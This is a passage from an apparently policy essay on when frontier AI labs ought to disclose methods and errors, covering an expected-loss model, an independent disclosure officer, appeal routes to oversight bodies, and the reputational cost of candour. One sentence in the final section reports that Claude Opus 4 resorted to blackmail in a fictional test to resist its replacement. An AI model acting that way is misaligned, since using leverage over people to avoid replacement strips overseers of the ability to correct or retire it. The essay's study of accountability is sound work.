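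Publishing the full architecture becomes worthwhile once rivals probably know it, but only by a small margin. If L were $600 million instead of $500 million, the expected loss at k = 0.9 would equal the benefit. The result also assumes that the lab has published nothing else about the design. Suppose it has already published the depth bound, which provides $40 million of the $60 million benefit. Publishing the rest of the architecture would then add a benefit of $20 million and an expected loss of 0.1 × (500 − 10) = $49 million, so the lab should keep the rest secret. A lab should therefore compare full disclosure not only with silence but also with the disclosure that would answer the public's question at the smallest expected loss.

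Because k tends to rise with time, a decision to withhold a method should expire. If the chance that rivals don't know the architecture starts at 0.8 and halves every six months, it falls to 0.1 after 18 months, when the architecture passes the test on its own. If the bound is already public, the rest passes after 30 months. The halving rate is invented, like the other figures, and a leak or a competitor's paper could raise k suddenly. A review every six months would catch most such changes, and the lab could hold an extra one after a leak.

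### Who decides

A lab that supplies its own estimates can get almost any answer it wants. For example, if it estimated L for the depth bound at $100 million, the expected loss at k = 0.2 would be $80 million and the bound would stay secret. This is a serious problem that a better formula cannot fix, so someone other than the lab has to check the estimates.

Inside the company, a disclosure officer should make the decision. This officer should not report to the product, legal or communications teams, or receive a bonus that depends on sales. Anthropic says its proposed transparency law would include a milder requirement, that each company name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for following its safety framework. But most senior employees of a frontier lab own shares in it, so the disclosure officer would still gain from secrecy that protected the lab's value. An appeal therefore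 has to go to someone outside management.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose such a route for evaluators' safety findings. Evaluators would report to a senior employee responsible for safety, take serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases go to the government. Applied to disclosure, it could work like this:

1. The officer publishes an item on the default list unless a colleague gives one of the permitted reasons within ten working days.
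2. An evaluator reads the item and the reason, and makes a separate estimate of the benefit and the loss.
3. If they disagree, the evaluator or any employee may appeal to an oversight body, which decides within 30 days.
4. If the evaluator still disagrees, the lab publishes the disagreement in words that do not reveal the secret.

The deadlines are only suggestions, but there have to be some, since a lab could otherwise win every argument by waiting.

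Anthropic's existing Long-Term Benefit Trust could hear appeals. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and since April 2026, according to Anthropic, it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. Deciding disputes about redactions would be a modest addition to these powers. At OpenAI, the board committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings could decide such disputes.

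Hatfield-Dodds asked how a lab should choose among dozens of would-be auditors when none has official status. The trust's power to approve reviewers also helps here, because a lab that chooses alone may prefer an agreeable auditor. He also asked what should happen if an auditor disagrees with the lab about how much risk is acceptable. Under the policy, the auditor would say so publicly, and the lab could publish a reply.

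Reporting to government is the hardest part of the route to set up voluntarily. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to give access to evaluators who may report them to the authorities. A lab could begin by allowing such reports only for an imminent danger or a suspected breach of the law.

A lab could still abandon the policy when it becomes inconvenient. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses one of a lab's risk thresholds in a way that seems harmless, the lab will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The policy should therefore require the lab to announce any weakening of the rules at least 30 days before it takes effect, with the oversight body's opinion attached. Employees and customers would then have time to object.

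### The price of candour

A lab that follows such a policy will sometimes look worse than a competitor that publishes less. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional test after learning that the engineer behind its replacement was having an affair. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised Anthropic's openness but thought the backlash would probably lead other companies to disclose less.

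Disclosing problems continues to expose labs to criticism. The lapse in Anthropic's biological weapons filters became a headline in The Next Web because the company had disclosed it. Redwood Research used the company's account of its training errors as evidence that its processes were inadequate.

Experts do give labs some credit for candour, however. Redwood Research wanted to encourage Anthropic to keep disclosing such errors. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of the company after reading the August report, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and would not have expected Anthropic to admit them all. His view depended on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst ones. An evaluator's statement about omissions would let a lab prove it had not done this, so an honest lab has its own reason to want one.

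The penalty can still outweigh the credit. For the training error in the table, suppose that the lab receives a tenth of the $15 million benefit, or $1.5 million, as increased trust, and that bad publicity costs it $5 million. Its total cost is $5.8 million at k = 0.2 and $5.1 million at k = 0.9. A purely self-interested lab would stay silent in both cases, although the public would gain far more than the lab would lose. What rivals know makes almost no difference here, so the silence has little to do with protecting secrets.

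Companies outside the AI industry behave in much the same way. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 notices about AI that American companies had filed for their investors, and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive. Partnership on AI found that even the companies that lead in reporting incidents and policy violations made only moderate progress on it between 2025 and 2026, and the rest made little.

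Regular reports in a standard form would reduce the penalty for disclosing errors. A training error attracts less attention on page 40 of a quarterly report that always has a section on training errors than in a special announcement. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend fixed schedules and uniform methods so that readers can compare companies and follow one company over time. A reader who knows the usual rate of such errors can tell whether 2.7% is alarming. But that comparison requires reports from several companies, so the first lab to adopt the format would bear most of the bad publicity. It could reduce that publicity by persuading competitors to adopt the format at the same time.

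Charnock, Moreno and colleagues share the AI Futures Project's worry that pressure to disclose could discourage labs from looking for bad results. Publishing a list of planned tests would help prevent this, as would letting evaluators run their own tests.

Lawsuits are harder for a lab to deal with alone. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that documents may become subject to compelled disclosure once a lab shares them with an evaluator. They propose that contracts specify how both sides will respond to legal demands, for example by asking the court to keep the material confidential. They also recommend a safe harbour, a promise by the lab not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope. No one has promised labs similar protection from lawsuits by their customers.

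Legislators could protect labs that promptly and voluntarily report training errors by barring plaintiffs from using those reports as proof of fault. American courts generally apply a similar rule to repairs made after an accident, which can't be used to prove that the owner was negligent, because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. Plaintiffs could still sue a lab over the harm and prove their case with other evidence. The protection should not cover an error that the lab hid and someone else discovered. Until such a rule exists, a lab's lawyers will have a reasonable argument for saying less, and the disclosure officer will need the authority to overrule them.
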